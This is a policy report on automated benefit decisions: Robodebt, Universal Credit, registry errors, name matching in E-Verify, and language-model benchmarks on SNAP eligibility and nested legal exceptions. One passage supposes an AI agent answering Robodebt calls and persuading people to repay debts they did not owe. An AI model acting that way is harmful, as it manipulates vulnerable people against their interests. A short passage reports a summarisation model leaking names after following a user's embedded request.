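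The scheme took years to stop, even though the department in charge of benefits policy had received advice in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled that department's staff in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for ministers, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The Ombudsman concluded that year that the scheme was operating within the law. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

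The government cancelled the debts and promised to return the money. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the basis for their assumptions when they plan such schemes, and publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. The first recommendation might have been enough to prevent this failure, because officials would have had to check what share of recipients had steady earnings.

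### Universal Credit: two paydays in one month

Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes, adjusts to earnings every month. Each claimant has an assessment period, a month that begins on the date of their claim, and the system counts the wages paid within it. It avoids Robodebt's mistake by using actual pay and dates, but it still goes wrong when a payday moves.

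Suppose a woman's assessment periods start on the last day of each month, which is also her payday. She is paid on 31 May, the first day of a period that ends on 29 June. Her next payday, 30 June, is a Sunday, so her employer pays her on Friday 28 June. The system counts two wages in that period and none in the next, although her earnings have not changed.

She also loses money overall. At the time of the court case, parents could earn a set amount each month, the work allowance, before their benefit fell by 63 pence for every further pound. For monthly pay *w* and allowance *A*, the deduction over two months is 2 × 0.63(*w* − *A*) if one wage falls in each assessment period. If both wages fall in one period, the deduction is 0.63(2*w* − *A*), which is 0.63*A* more, because she cannot use the allowance for the month without wages. In 2020 the allowance for a parent who also received help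 with housing costs was £292, so each double payday cost her about £184, unless the larger deduction had already reduced her benefit to nothing.

Four single mothers took the government to court over this. One of them, Danielle Johnson, who worked in a school kitchen, was losing about £500 a year. Tens of thousands of people probably had the same problem. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that the department had read its own regulations correctly, but ruled that it had acted irrationally in refusing to make an exception for such a predictable problem. New regulations in November 2020 let the department move one of the two monthly wages into a different period.

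The new rule also left some people out. Workers paid every four weeks have 13 paydays a year, so at least one monthly period contains two. Sharon Pantellerisco, a mother paid this way, worked enough hours over the year to escape a cap on total benefits. But the department tested her earnings monthly, and four weeks' pay fell just short of the threshold in most months. The Court of Appeal ruled against her in 2021.

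### Norwegian child benefit: automatic for most families

Norway pays child benefit without an application to most families whose child is born in the country, because the population register already holds the necessary information. This removes almost all the work of learning about the benefit and claiming it. Parents generally still have to apply if they have moved from abroad, the child was born abroad, or one parent works in another European country.

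*Digitization or Equality* (Karl Kristian Larsson, 2021) found that disadvantaged parents were more likely to have to apply for the benefit rather than receive it automatically. The designers had assumed that Norwegian registers contain all the relevant information about a family. When they don't, the family has to use the old process. These parents bear an extra burden, and some presumably never claim the benefit. Because this is not a wrongful denial, there was no ruling to overturn, and there is no count of victims.

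GAO reports that 26 US states were not running automatic Medicaid renewals for certain groups, such as people with disabilities or people over 65. In some states, this was because these people's files were in older computer systems that couldn't connect to the necessary data. People in these groups therefore had to fill in a form, though they were probably the least able to deal with one.

Agencies should keep the automatic route because it saves many people a lot of trouble. But an agency that looks only at its average processing time won't notice the families who still have to apply. It should spend some of the savings on helping them.

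### The Dutch registry: one wrong entry in many places

Automatic services depend on shared records, so a mistake in one record spreads to the services that use it. *The Digital Cage* (2018), by Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak, is a case study of this problem in the Dutch civil registry. Municipalities keep the registry, and many other organisations take names, addresses and family relationships from it. Public bodies generally have to use the registry's data instead of asking people again. This is convenient for most people, since they only have to report a change of address once.

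If a municipality can't find someone at their registered address, it may, after an inquiry, record that they have left for an unknown destination. Other organisations receive the change and act on it, so the person can lose benefits or health insurance. Each organisation has followed its rules, but none has decided whether the person should lose all this support at once.

To correct the entry, the person has to go back to the municipality, which will ask for an address that someone sleeping on friends' sofas may not have. Even when the municipality corrects the entry, other agencies don't necessarily reverse what they did in the meantime. The designers assumed that everyone lives at one stable address, so the people at risk are those whose housing is already precarious. A case study of how this happens can't show how common it is.

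### Which of these could a better model have repaired?

Some of these failures came from the law itself, some from data that were wrong or too coarse, and some from software that didn't do what the law required. The judgements in the last column are inferences.

| Case | Where the fault lay | What a more capable model could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid renewals | Software that followed a misreading of a sound rule | A good deal, by checking the program against the regulation |
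| Robodebt | Annual data used for a fortnightly test, despite legal advice | Little, beyond another warning |
| Universal Credit | The regulations | Nothing in the award itself, though it could have found the problem earlier |
| Norwegian child benefit | Registers that lack facts about some families | Help with the application |
| Dutch registry | A wrong entry, and a duty on others to use it | It could notice a contradiction but not overrule the record |

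Medicaid is the most encouraging case for AI. A language model can read a regulation, invent a mother and son with different income limits, and run them through the program to see who loses coverage. It might misread the rule as Illinois did, but a second reading takes little effort, and the test family would have exposed the error.

A more sophisticated program would not have fixed Robodebt, even though its software seems the crudest of the systems described here. Countless patterns of work add up to the same annual income, so no model can recover 26 fortnightly figures from one total. A good system would flag this and prompt for payslips. Lawyers had already told officials that the annual total was not enough.

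An agent that calculated Danielle Johnson's Universal Credit award perfectly would have arrived at the same unfair figure. If it had corrected the figure on its own initiative, it would have been paying her against the regulations, and few people would want software to have that power. Because the date of the claim fixes the assessment periods, an agent working for Johnson could have warned her about the clash with her payday and suggested claiming a few days later, if she could afford to wait.

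All of these cases come from government, where courts, auditors and royal commissions can force agencies to disclose the facts. A bank that averages a seasonal worker's income, or an insurer that cancels a whole family's policy over one missing document, can make the same mistakes with less chance that anyone will count them.

A capable AI agent could also make a bad system last longer. If one had answered the phones for Robodebt, it could have patiently explained the calculation, offered a repayment plan and persuaded more people to pay money they did not owe.

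## What happens when a name or document is not in the expected form?

Before an agency's software can help or refuse someone, it usually has to find them in a database. An AI agent has to do this too, often starting from a phone photograph of a document. A person can lose a benefit or a job because of a mistake made between the photograph and the decision. These mistakes have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another.

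### From a photograph to a decision

The process has roughly five steps:

1. Software reads the document, which means turning the image into text.
2. It extracts the fields, working out which piece of text is the surname, which is the date of birth, and so on.
3. It normalises them, for example by putting every name into capitals and every date into the same order.
4. It compares the result with a record, such as a wage file or an immigration database.
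5. If the two disagree, a person or a program decides whether to accept the difference, ask for more proof or refuse.

If each step worked 98 percent of the time and errors occurred at random, about one case in ten would contain an error. But errors probably cluster in certain cases. Someone whose passport has an unusual layout is also more likely to have a name that the database stores oddly, so the same people may run into trouble at several steps.

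### Reading the document and finding the fields

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity document checks, lists distorted perspective, uneven lighting, motion blur and compression among the problems with phone photographs. Anyone can take a blurry photograph and retake it, but extraction errors are harder to fix because the applicant often can't see them.

A foreign birth certificate may put the family name first, use a different calendar, or show the father's name where the software expects a surname. Software built around fixed templates fails on a layout it has no template for. A language model that accepts images can try to read any layout, which should help people with unfamiliar documents. But it may return a well-formatted wrong answer where template-based software would have returned an error.

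The given name field in Sari's passport is correctly empty. If the agency's database doesn't accept an empty field, the agent has to enter a placeholder like the "FNU" on her work permit. Incomplete birth dates cause the same problem. Some people's documents give only a year, and if a form requires a day and month, a clerk may enter 1 January, which then looks like an exact birth date.

Informal proof of income may not contain the field an agent needs to extract. A cleaner paid in cash might have a notebook and a letter from a client. Sari has weeks of statements from two apps. An agent that has to return one figure for "monthly income" must choose a period and average over it, which is close to what Robodebt did. It would be safer for the agent to extract each payment with its date and leave the calculation to a rule that someone can inspect.

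### Can a language model tell that it is a name?

Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested 12 language models on a narrower task, picking out private information in short texts. They collected about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. "Albanir", for example, a rare Brazilian name, is one letter away from "Albania". They put each name into five two-sentence texts that would make sense whether the name referred to a person or a thing.

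GPT-5 found 97 percent of common American first names but only 72 percent of unusual ones, and 12 percent of those that resembled minerals. The smaller GPT-5-mini did better, at 86 percent. Models also classified the same name differently depending on the sentence around it.

These results are already dated. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that two Gemini 3.0 models found 92 to 93 percent of the unusual names, and they conclude that the test needs to be harder. People also found the test hard. In a small survey that concentrated on names the models often got wrong, volunteers classified about two-thirds of the unusual names as people. Pham and colleagues argue, however, that a person would rarely overlook such a name altogether, whereas the models sometimes did.

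A form avoids much of this difficulty because the label "surname" identifies the text as a name. The test is more relevant to chats, case notes and letters from employers, where names are not labelled. Telling the model what to expect helps there too. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 78 to 95 percent when its instructions mentioned unusual names and included an example much like the test, though an agency could not usually give such a strong hint.

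Pham and colleagues found another problem when they tested the instructions behind Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising users' conversations without private details. In test conversations where the user asked for a text to be rephrased but wanted an unusual name kept intact even if it looked like a typo, the share of summaries that leaked the name rose from about 4 to 18 percent. This happened because the model sometimes applied the user's request to its own summary. Someone with a name like Sari's has good reason to write "this is not a mistake, please don't change it", so agents will often receive such notes.

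### One person, several versions

A model can read a name correctly and still produce a version of it that no database contains. The best evidence on why this happens comes from E-Verify, the system US employers use to check whether new hires may legally work. Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012), which the government commissioned, combined federal staff interviews with an analysis of 8.2 million cases from fiscal year 2009.

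Some of the differences came from the agencies' own systems. The Social Security Administration stored up to 21 characters of a surname, immigration cards had room for 30, and the arrival record for temporary visitors had room for 19. A 25-letter surname would therefore appear in full on the immigration card but be cut to different lengths in the other two records.

People with two surnames had a similar problem. Staff told Westat that a person's documents sometimes listed different parts of a compound name, and that some people entered the second part as a middle name. Staff also had difficulty with names from countries where the surname comes first. Software can handle some of these cases by removing hyphens and trying the parts of a name in more than one order.

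Transliteration, the conversion of a name from one alphabet to another, is harder because there may be several correct spellings. The Russian name "Yevgeny" can also be spelled "Evgenii", which is three letter changes away, while "Yevgenia", a woman's name, is only two away. A program that counts letter changes would therefore rate "Yevgenia" as a closer match for Yevgeny than a passport that spells his name "Evgenii". It needs to use the original spelling or a list of known variants.

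When someone has changed their name, comparing spellings may not help. Westat found that 51 percent of the immigration-record mismatches that workers resolved involved completely different first and last names. The matching program already tolerated some small differences, so this share doesn't describe mismatches in general. Only a document such as a marriage certificate, or an updated record, can connect two completely different names. At the time, updating a name on immigration papers cost between $330 and $460, unless the agency had made the mistake.

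### Matching Sari's name

Suppose Sari types her only name into both name boxes of the SNAP form, so her application reads "SARI SARI". An exact match accepts a record only if every character is the same. It would find her earnings from the delivery app that lists her as "Sari Sari", but miss her passport and work permit.

A common way to allow for small differences is edit distance, the smallest number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one piece of text into another. The program accepts a record if the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold. The table compares "SARI SARI" with Sari's three records and the records of three invented strangers, counting the space as a character.

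| Record | Whose is it? | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| SARI SARI (delivery app) | Sari's | 0 |
| SARA SARI | A stranger's | 1 |
| SITI SARI | A stranger's | 2 |
| DEWI SARI | A stranger's | 3 |
| FNU SARI (work permit) | Sari's | 4 |
| SARI (passport) | Sari's | 5 |

A false rejection happens when the program refuses a record that is Sari's, and a false match when it accepts one that isn't. Raising the threshold gives these results:

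| Threshold | False rejections | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact match) | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 |

Raising the threshold can reduce false rejections and increase false matches, but never the reverse. This can be a good tradeoff for a typing error in a long name, since a threshold of 1 recovers the right record and probably admits few strangers. It is a bad tradeoff for Sari, because raising the threshold from 0 to 3 admits all three strangers without recovering any of her records.

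False matches also do harm. Pham and colleagues mention credit agencies that marked people as criminals in their files because their names resembled those of criminals under government sanctions. In a benefits office, a false match could make a stranger's wages look like income that Sari had hidden.

Teaching the program how offices record single names would work better. Westat lists three conventions: leaving one field blank, entering the name twice, and inserting an abbreviation. Sari has one document of each kind. If the program converts all three to "single name: SARI", her records match exactly and the three strangers no longer appear as matches.

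Other people whose only name is Sari would still match, as would anyone actually named Sari Sari, so the program needs another fact to tell them apart. A full date of birth works very well. If birth dates were spread evenly over 40 years, a stranger would have about a 1 in 14,600 chance of sharing Sari's exact date. If her documents gave only a year, the chance would be 1 in 40. People with a single name and no recorded birthday are therefore especially hard to match safely.

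### What mismatches did to American workers

When an employer enters the details from a new worker's form into E-Verify, the system compares them with Social Security records and, for noncitizens, immigration records. If it can't confirm that the person may work, it issues a provisional warning, which the worker can contest. If the worker doesn't contest it or fails to resolve it, a final refusal usually follows, and the employer must dismiss the worker or risk a penalty.

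Westat calculated how often workers received a warning although E-Verify later confirmed that they were allowed to work:

| Type of name | Citizens | Noncitizens |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Only one name | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Punctuation in the first name | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| No feature that often causes errors | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Having only one name roughly doubled the risk of a wrongful warning. But names don't explain most of the gap between citizens and noncitizens, since noncitizens with straightforward names still received wrongful warnings seven times as often. The most common cause in both groups was that the system couldn't confirm the person's citizenship or permission to work. The rate of wrongful warnings was 0.7 percent for permanent residents and 4.2 percent for other noncitizens, whose status changes more often.

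Foreign-born citizens can have trouble with E-Verify because Social Security may still list them as noncitizens. *Statement of Jessie Hahn* (2025), an immigrants' rights group's testimony to Congress, gives error rates of 3.2 percent for naturalised citizens and 0.1 percent for citizens born in the country. The figures appear to come from 2008. That spring, E-Verify began to check naturalisation records too, and Westat reports that the rate for naturalised citizens then fell sharply.

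All these rates leave out authorised workers who never got the system's finding corrected. Westat estimated that about 12,000 authorised workers received final refusals in 2009, or 6 percent of all final refusals. Name mismatches accounted for about 38 percent of these wrongful refusals, according to the *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings*, published by USCIS, the immigration agency that runs the system. Mismatched birth dates were rarer but an especially unreliable sign that someone wasn't authorised to work. When the name matched the immigration record but the birth date didn't, about a third of those finally refused were authorised.

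Many of the workers who were wrongly refused may never have known there was a problem. Westat estimated that if employers had told every authorised worker about the warning and how to contest it, 1 percent of final refusals would have been wrongful instead of 6 percent. The estimate depends on a statistical model, but it suggests that the last of the five steps did more harm than the matching. A service can still work with a fair number of mismatches if it tells people about them and gives them a realistic way to respond.

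USCIS does not count the provisional warnings as errors, because E-Verify correctly detected that the data differed. That is a reasonable way to judge a program that compares text but a poor way to judge a service, because the worker has to spend time proving something that was true all along. An AI agent could score very well at spotting discrepancies and still create a lot of unnecessary work.

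Requiring exact spelling also did little to stop fraud. An earlier evaluation by Westat estimated that about half of unauthorised workers got through by using borrowed identities or other fraudulent means. Copying a real person's details exactly avoids the mismatch that an honest person has to explain when their name is not in the expected form.

These figures are old. Hahn told Congress in November 2025 that error rates had fallen since, but that no current external evaluation was available. NumbersUSA (2023), a group that favours E-Verify, says the system confirms 98.32 percent of queries automatically and another 0.17 percent after follow-up. The remainder includes unauthorised workers and any authorised workers who didn't contest the warning, and the totals don't show how many belong to each group.

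Benefit agencies also check people against Social Security and immigration records, so they should encounter the same kinds of mismatch. The rates may well differ, because the programmes serve different people and use different matching rules.

### Stricter identity checks in Jharkhand

The Indian state of Jharkhand tested the trade-off between fraud and exclusion on a much larger scale when it linked its subsidised food programme to Aadhaar, a national identity number tied to fingerprints and iris scans, and began to require biometric checks. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) used randomised and natural experiments to study the reforms. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point.

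Between 2016 and 2018, Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it said belonged to "ghost beneficiaries", people who didn't exist. According to The Wire, a sample survey by the same researchers found that close to 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues think even the researchers' summary is too kind to the reforms. They call the result "pain without gain" and argue that reconciliation, a short-lived later stage, doesn't change that verdict. Muralidharan and colleagues have defended their interpretation. The two sides disagree about how much the state gained, but both accept that people entitled to food lost it.

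A fingerprint check at a ration shop is very different from an AI agent reading a passport, so these percentages won't apply to the agent. The experience is still relevant to what an agency should do at the fifth step. Failing to link a person to a record is weak evidence of fraud, particularly where many honest people have incomplete records, so an agent with the power to close cases should not treat it as proof of fraud.

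### Identity proofing with a selfie

Many online services now ask people to photograph an identity card and then themselves, and software decides whether the card is genuine and the faces match. The US General Services Administration recruited volunteers to try five commercial products on their own phones. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed results from 3,991 people who completed all the checks.

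The best product rejected 10.5 percent of genuine users, three others rejected between 14 and 16 percent, and the worst rejected 53.1 percent. These rates are far higher than the share of authorised workers who received a warning from E-Verify, although E-Verify does a different job. The volunteers didn't learn whether they had passed, so they couldn't try again after a failure as a real applicant might. But the results also exclude people who gave up partway, who may have found the technology harder to use.

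One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than its average, by more than chance would explain. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often. The threshold may again be the reason. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tests AI models on face verification, notes that a single threshold can produce different error rates in different groups. If one group's genuine matches tend to score lower, the same threshold rejects more of them.

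An equity test alone can make a bad product look good. The product that rejected more than half of all users had no group outside its statistical margins, because it rejected all groups at broadly similar rates. An agency should therefore look at the overall rejection rate as well as the gaps between groups. It also needs to know how many impostors get through, which this analysis did not measure.

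A rejection could result from a problem at any step, such as a bad photograph, a failed document check or a failed face match, and Fatima and colleagues did not separate these causes. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* says its researchers planned to examine each step and check whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. The volunteers used American identity cards, so the results don't cover Sari's passport.

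### When the name is right but the treatment differs

A name can also cause trouble even when software reads and matches it correctly, as it did for the parents with Muslim names who wrote to Danish schools. Better scanning or matching wouldn't stop a language model from treating people differently based on associations with their names.

One partial remedy is to withhold the name from the agent whenever it doesn't need it. The agent needs Sari's name to find her records, but not to explain the household rules or list acceptable proof of income. Her language, country of birth or immigration status may still suggest much of what her name would. The studies above did not measure how an agent's answers change with the applicant's name.

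None of these studies tested a complete AI agent either. Pham and colleagues gave models typed sentences, E-Verify compared details that employers had entered, and Fatima and colleagues examined specialised products for checking identity cards. The studies therefore don't establish how accurately a current model would extract fields from a foreign birth certificate or a notebook of cash payments, or what an agent would do if the result disagreed with a government database. The agent might recognise "FNU" as a placeholder and resolve the problem without contacting Sari, or it might ask her for proof of her first name.

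An agency that already uses an agent could learn from its own cases if it kept the original image, the text the agent read, the fields the agent filled in, the record it compared them with and the reason for its decision. A caseworker could then see whether the agent misread Sari's passport, failed to match a name it had read correctly, or matched it and asked her for more proof anyway.

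## How well do language models handle complicated households and legal statuses?

After an agency has read Sari's documents and found her records, an AI agent applying the rules to her case has to consider together an asylum claim, a citizen child who is not her son, and an income that changes every week. Researchers have tested language models on questions like these, mostly about SNAP and mostly in conversations with other language models rather than applicants.

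### A test built from SNAP questions

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026) has the most detailed results. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built it to test whether people who can't get through to a SNAP office could rely on a general-purpose model instead. The company worked with SNAP policy experts and received funding from the Center for Civic Futures.

The test has 459 scenarios from all 50 states, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. Each starts with a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP in Indiana. The model is given further facts, such as the size of the bonus, only if they come up in the conversation. Each scenario also has a reference answer, a list of about seven criteria that a reliable reply should meet. Vals AI bases its published scores on 230 randomly chosen scenarios.

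In a study first published in June 2026 and since revised, Vals AI tested a dozen models in single replies and in conversations, each with and without web search. GPT-5.5 played the applicant and answered the tested model's questions. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the results against the criteria.

Using a model as the grader adds some error. Opus 4.7 agreed with experts on 80.6 percent of the 124 criteria that both graded. It failed 15 criteria that the experts had passed, and passed 7 that the experts had failed, so the published scores may be slightly too low.

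### How the models scored

On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90 percent and Wonder Full with 73.75 percent. In late November, Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* page still listed Opus 5 first. These scores come from conversations with web search, the condition in which models do best on average.

Scores on the test are rising. Claude Fable 5, the best model in June, gets 70.43 percent on the current version, and Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* describes similar progress on a question about savings. But some newer models score lower than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64 percent, six points below Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63 percent, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency that upgrades its agent's model could therefore make the advice worse without noticing.

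Opus 5 had the best score, but it cost $3.95 per scenario and needed 30 minutes of working time. MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.94 percent for $0.08 per scenario. Thirty minutes is a long wait for a chat response, although callers to state phone lines routinely wait more than an hour.

Vals AI published scores by topic only for the twelve models in the June study. The table gives their average in conversations with web search.

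| Topic | Questions | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Student eligibility | 10 | 66.2% |
| Verification | 10 | 56.0% |
| Household composition | 22 | 55.1% |
| Income | 43 | 54.8% |
| Citizenship and immigration status | 6 | 51.7% |
| Denial | 3 | 41.2% |
| All topics | 230 | 58.4% |

The twelve models scored slightly below their overall average on the topics that matter most to Sari, such as families and legal statuses, but they missed a good deal on the other topics too. Current models presumably do better on all these topics, since the best of the twelve reached only 68.1 percent overall.

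Accuracy on unusual cases may be lower than the averages, because each topic's average includes both easy and hard questions. The SNAP experts who examined the results found that accuracy dropped on questions that, like Sari's, combine several rules, such as those on household composition, income deductions and state limits.

Vals AI designed the test around common problems, and acknowledges that it has too few immigration questions and too many questions from California and New York. The immigration average is based on six questions, so a different six could easily have changed it by several points. The test may not include anyone with a rare combination of circumstances.

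In *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, Ponak describes a smaller pilot that found the same weaknesses in small, older models. On 30 SNAP questions, the models generally did well on basic income limits but struggled with families whose members have different immigration statuses and with refugees who had become permanent residents.

The second group's legal status can change over time. Under the 2025 law, a refugee no longer qualifies for SNAP as a refugee, but a permanent resident still can. A model that applies the old rule will wrongly classify the refugee as eligible, while one that reflects only the news that refugees lost SNAP may wrongly classify the permanent resident as ineligible.

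### What a score of 77 percent means

The scores are based on individual criteria rather than on whether a whole answer is correct. A reply that meets five of seven criteria adds five passes and two failures to the total, regardless of which two it missed.

Sari's question might have a reference answer with these seven criteria:

1. She can't receive SNAP herself.
2. Her nephew may be able to.
3. Her income will count.
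4. She doesn't need a court order.
5. She can file now and complete the form later.
6. The reply explains where to apply.
7. The reply explains where to get free help.

A reply would score 86 percent whether it missed only the second criterion or only the seventh. Missing the second would probably lead Sari to close the chat and never apply, while missing the seventh would do her little harm. Vals AI plans to classify questions by how much is at stake, which would help, but here the stakes differ between criteria within a single question.

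We can't calculate the share of fully correct answers from the published scores. If Opus 5 missed criteria at random, only about one reply in six would meet all seven (0.77⁷ ≈ 0.16). Misses probably cluster in the harder scenarios, so the real share should be higher, but it could not be much above 77 percent. The scores therefore don't support Vals AI's statement, made when it first released the test, that people using the best model would get incorrect answers nearly 30 percent of the time. The share of replies with something missing could be much larger, and the share that would mislead someone about their eligibility could be much smaller.

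### Facts that never come up

Models sometimes give wrong or useless answers because they don't have the facts, as when Sari asks about asylum seekers without mentioning her nephew.

Conversation made a large difference in the revised June study:

| Average of twelve models | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Being able to converse added 24.5 points, while web search alone added 4.5. Vals AI compares the conversation to a good eligibility interview, in which a caseworker asks questions to find out what matters.

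The size of the gain from conversation is uncertain. In the first version of the test, conversation added only about 7 points. The gain grew in the revised version mostly because single replies scored far lower. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 53.1 to 36.6 percent on single replies, while its score in conversations with web search rose from 62.1 to 68.1 percent. The model had not become much better at interviewing people between versions, so the way Vals AI ran or graded the single replies must have changed.

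It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the model's own questions. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, the tested model asks no questions, while the simulated user asks five follow-up questions, including whether the model is sure which rule the state applies. The simulated user's instructions for that conversation consist largely of points that a good answer should contain. If many of the conversations went this way, a model would do worse with an applicant who doesn't know what to bring up than it did in the test.

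A tax test from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, is stricter about missing facts. The agent gets some of a taxpayer's facts, official guidance and an empty tax return. It has to get the remaining facts by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what is asked. DAPLab tested nine models and found the task still challenging. The result suggests that missing facts are a problem in taxes as well as benefits, and they should matter in any service where people don't know which of their circumstances count.

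An agent can't solve this just by asking more questions. Each extra question adds to the compliance burden, and some, such as those about immigration status, may frighten people away. A question is useful if its answer could change the outcome. For Sari, asking whether anyone under 18 lives with her would help more than asking a dozen questions about her asylum claim.

The right questions depend on the programme. The Beeck Center at Georgetown University notes that a young mother in California may belong to her parent's tax household for Medicaid purposes but not share food costs with that parent for SNAP, or the other way round. An agent that asks "How many people are in your household?" and uses the answer for both programmes may count income she never receives. It would need to ask who buys food together and who claims whom on a tax return.

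### Exceptions to exceptions

A model can also reach the wrong answer even when it has every fact and the full text of the rule. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong* with rules of the form "A is required, unless B applies, unless C overrides B".

They wrote 225 scenarios in four areas. Two are real requirements for British citizenship, and the others are an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented construction insurance policy modelled on real clauses. Each model received the rule and a list of facts, and answered yes or no. The invented law on crews has this structure:

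1. A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence.
2. Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt from that requirement.
3. The age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions.
4. Pilots with at least 1,000 flight hours are exempt whatever their age or mission.

A pilot passes by having the required hours and licence, by being 60 or over and not flying an orbital mission, or by having 1,000 hours. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore passes, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this pilot on all three tries. They seem to have treated the 1,000-hour rule as if it also depended on age.

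The strongest models made no mistakes on the two citizenship requirements, which have alternative routes but no chains of exceptions. On the 68 spacecraft scenarios in March 2026, GPT-5.4 also made no mistakes, but Opus 4.6 got seven wrong (10 percent), Sonnet 4.6 six (9 percent) and the smaller GPT-5-mini 17 (25 percent). All the errors in that first round were wrongful refusals, which are the worse kind of error for people with atypical circumstances, since exemptions exist largely for them.

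When Simpson and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently, its wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but it also approved 20 pilots who should have failed. They tried only one instruction of this kind in full, so another might work better.

Several of the failures had disappeared by April. Under the same model name and with the same instructions, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, up from 61. GPT-5.4 had missed two of 58 insurance scenarios in March but got all of them right in April, along with 16 new ones. Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse on spacecraft, dropping from 62 correct to 60. Simpson and colleagues emphasise the instability because an agency that tests a model in March may be running something different in April. Their concern is fair, though the larger changes were improvements.

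Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which develops a competing product that uses a language model to turn a law into formal rules and a conventional program to apply them. The product's perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because Simpson and colleagues used the product's own rules as the answer key. They also compared it with language models on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions. Only the product was right in 34 cases, and only Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 13, a net advantage for the product of about two percentage points.

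The researchers withdrew an earlier claim that GPT-5.4 did worse when it reasoned less, because they couldn't reproduce the result. They also corrected a score for GPT-5.3 from 27 to 64 percent after finding that their software had cut off some of its replies. Their scenarios and results are public.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a related system, built by researchers without a product to sell. A language model encodes the rules of California's SNAP programme, and a logic program checks whether official explanations of decisions comply with them. Drawing on 50 appeal cases, the researchers found violations in explanations that looked reasonable to a human reader. The system checks only the explanation, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean that the decision was wrong.

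When given the rule and the facts, the models in the study usually handled nested exceptions correctly. Those models are already several generations old, so nested exceptions seem to be a shrinking problem under these conditions. But applicants don't provide a tidy list of facts and the relevant pages of the regulations.

### Four turns in Sari's answer

In the example of Sari's household, the model also has to find the facts and rules. SNAP's federal gross income limit is 130 percent of the poverty line, or $2,888 a month for a family of three in fiscal year 2026, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP's "Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility" Supports Working Families*. States can raise that limit.

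Suppose that Sari's countable income comes to 150 percent of the poverty line and that her state has raised its limit to 185 percent. (This leaves aside how the agency counts household size when one member can't receive benefits.) The answer to "Can we get SNAP?" changes with each rule that the model takes into account:

| Step | Rule | Answer if the model stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People with pending asylum claims can't receive SNAP | No |
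| 2 | Sari's status doesn't exclude her nephew, who is a citizen | Yes, for him |
| 3 | Her income counts because he depends on her, and it is above 130 percent | No |
| 4 | Her state has raised the limit to 185 percent | Yes, he passes the income limit |

If *I* is the countable income and *S* is the state's raised limit, both as percentages of the poverty line, the nephew passes when *I* ≤ 130, or when the state has raised its limit and *I* ≤ *S*. A current model should evaluate this simple formula easily. It's harder to determine that the formula is needed, because the model needs information about the nephew to get past step 1, and about Sari's state and earnings to get past steps 2 and 3.

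A model that stops at step 2 leads Sari to believe that her income doesn't matter to her application. If she leaves it off the form, the agency may later treat the omission as concealment. A model that stops at step 3 gives the most convincing wrong answer, because it cites a real limit and its arithmetic is correct.

Even the final "yes" means only that the household meets the income limit. SNAP pays less as income rises, so the benefit could be small, although the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities puts the average at about $150 a month for working families who qualified through the higher income limits.

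### Rules that are hard to find

In a state that has kept the federal limit, the answer at step 4 is still no. A model could reason perfectly and still give Sari the neighbouring state's answer. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) measures this mistake, in which models substitute one state's policy figure for another's.

State income limits are public, but some procedures are not, such as how long unspent SNAP money stays on a benefit card in Missouri after the household stops qualifying. A simulated user asks about this in the sample conversation from Public Benefits Bench. Under federal rules, each state chooses whether to remove the money after nine months without any use of the card or nine months after each deposit, even if the person uses the card every week.

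The tested model tried to find out which of the two methods Missouri uses, but the state's website didn't give the rule and its policy memos were behind a password. The model told the user this, explained both methods and advised spending each deposit within nine months, which is safe under either. According to the reference answer, Missouri uses the second method, and the grader judged that the response met three of the five criteria. Someone who followed the advice would have lost no money, but they could have if the model had confidently described the first method.

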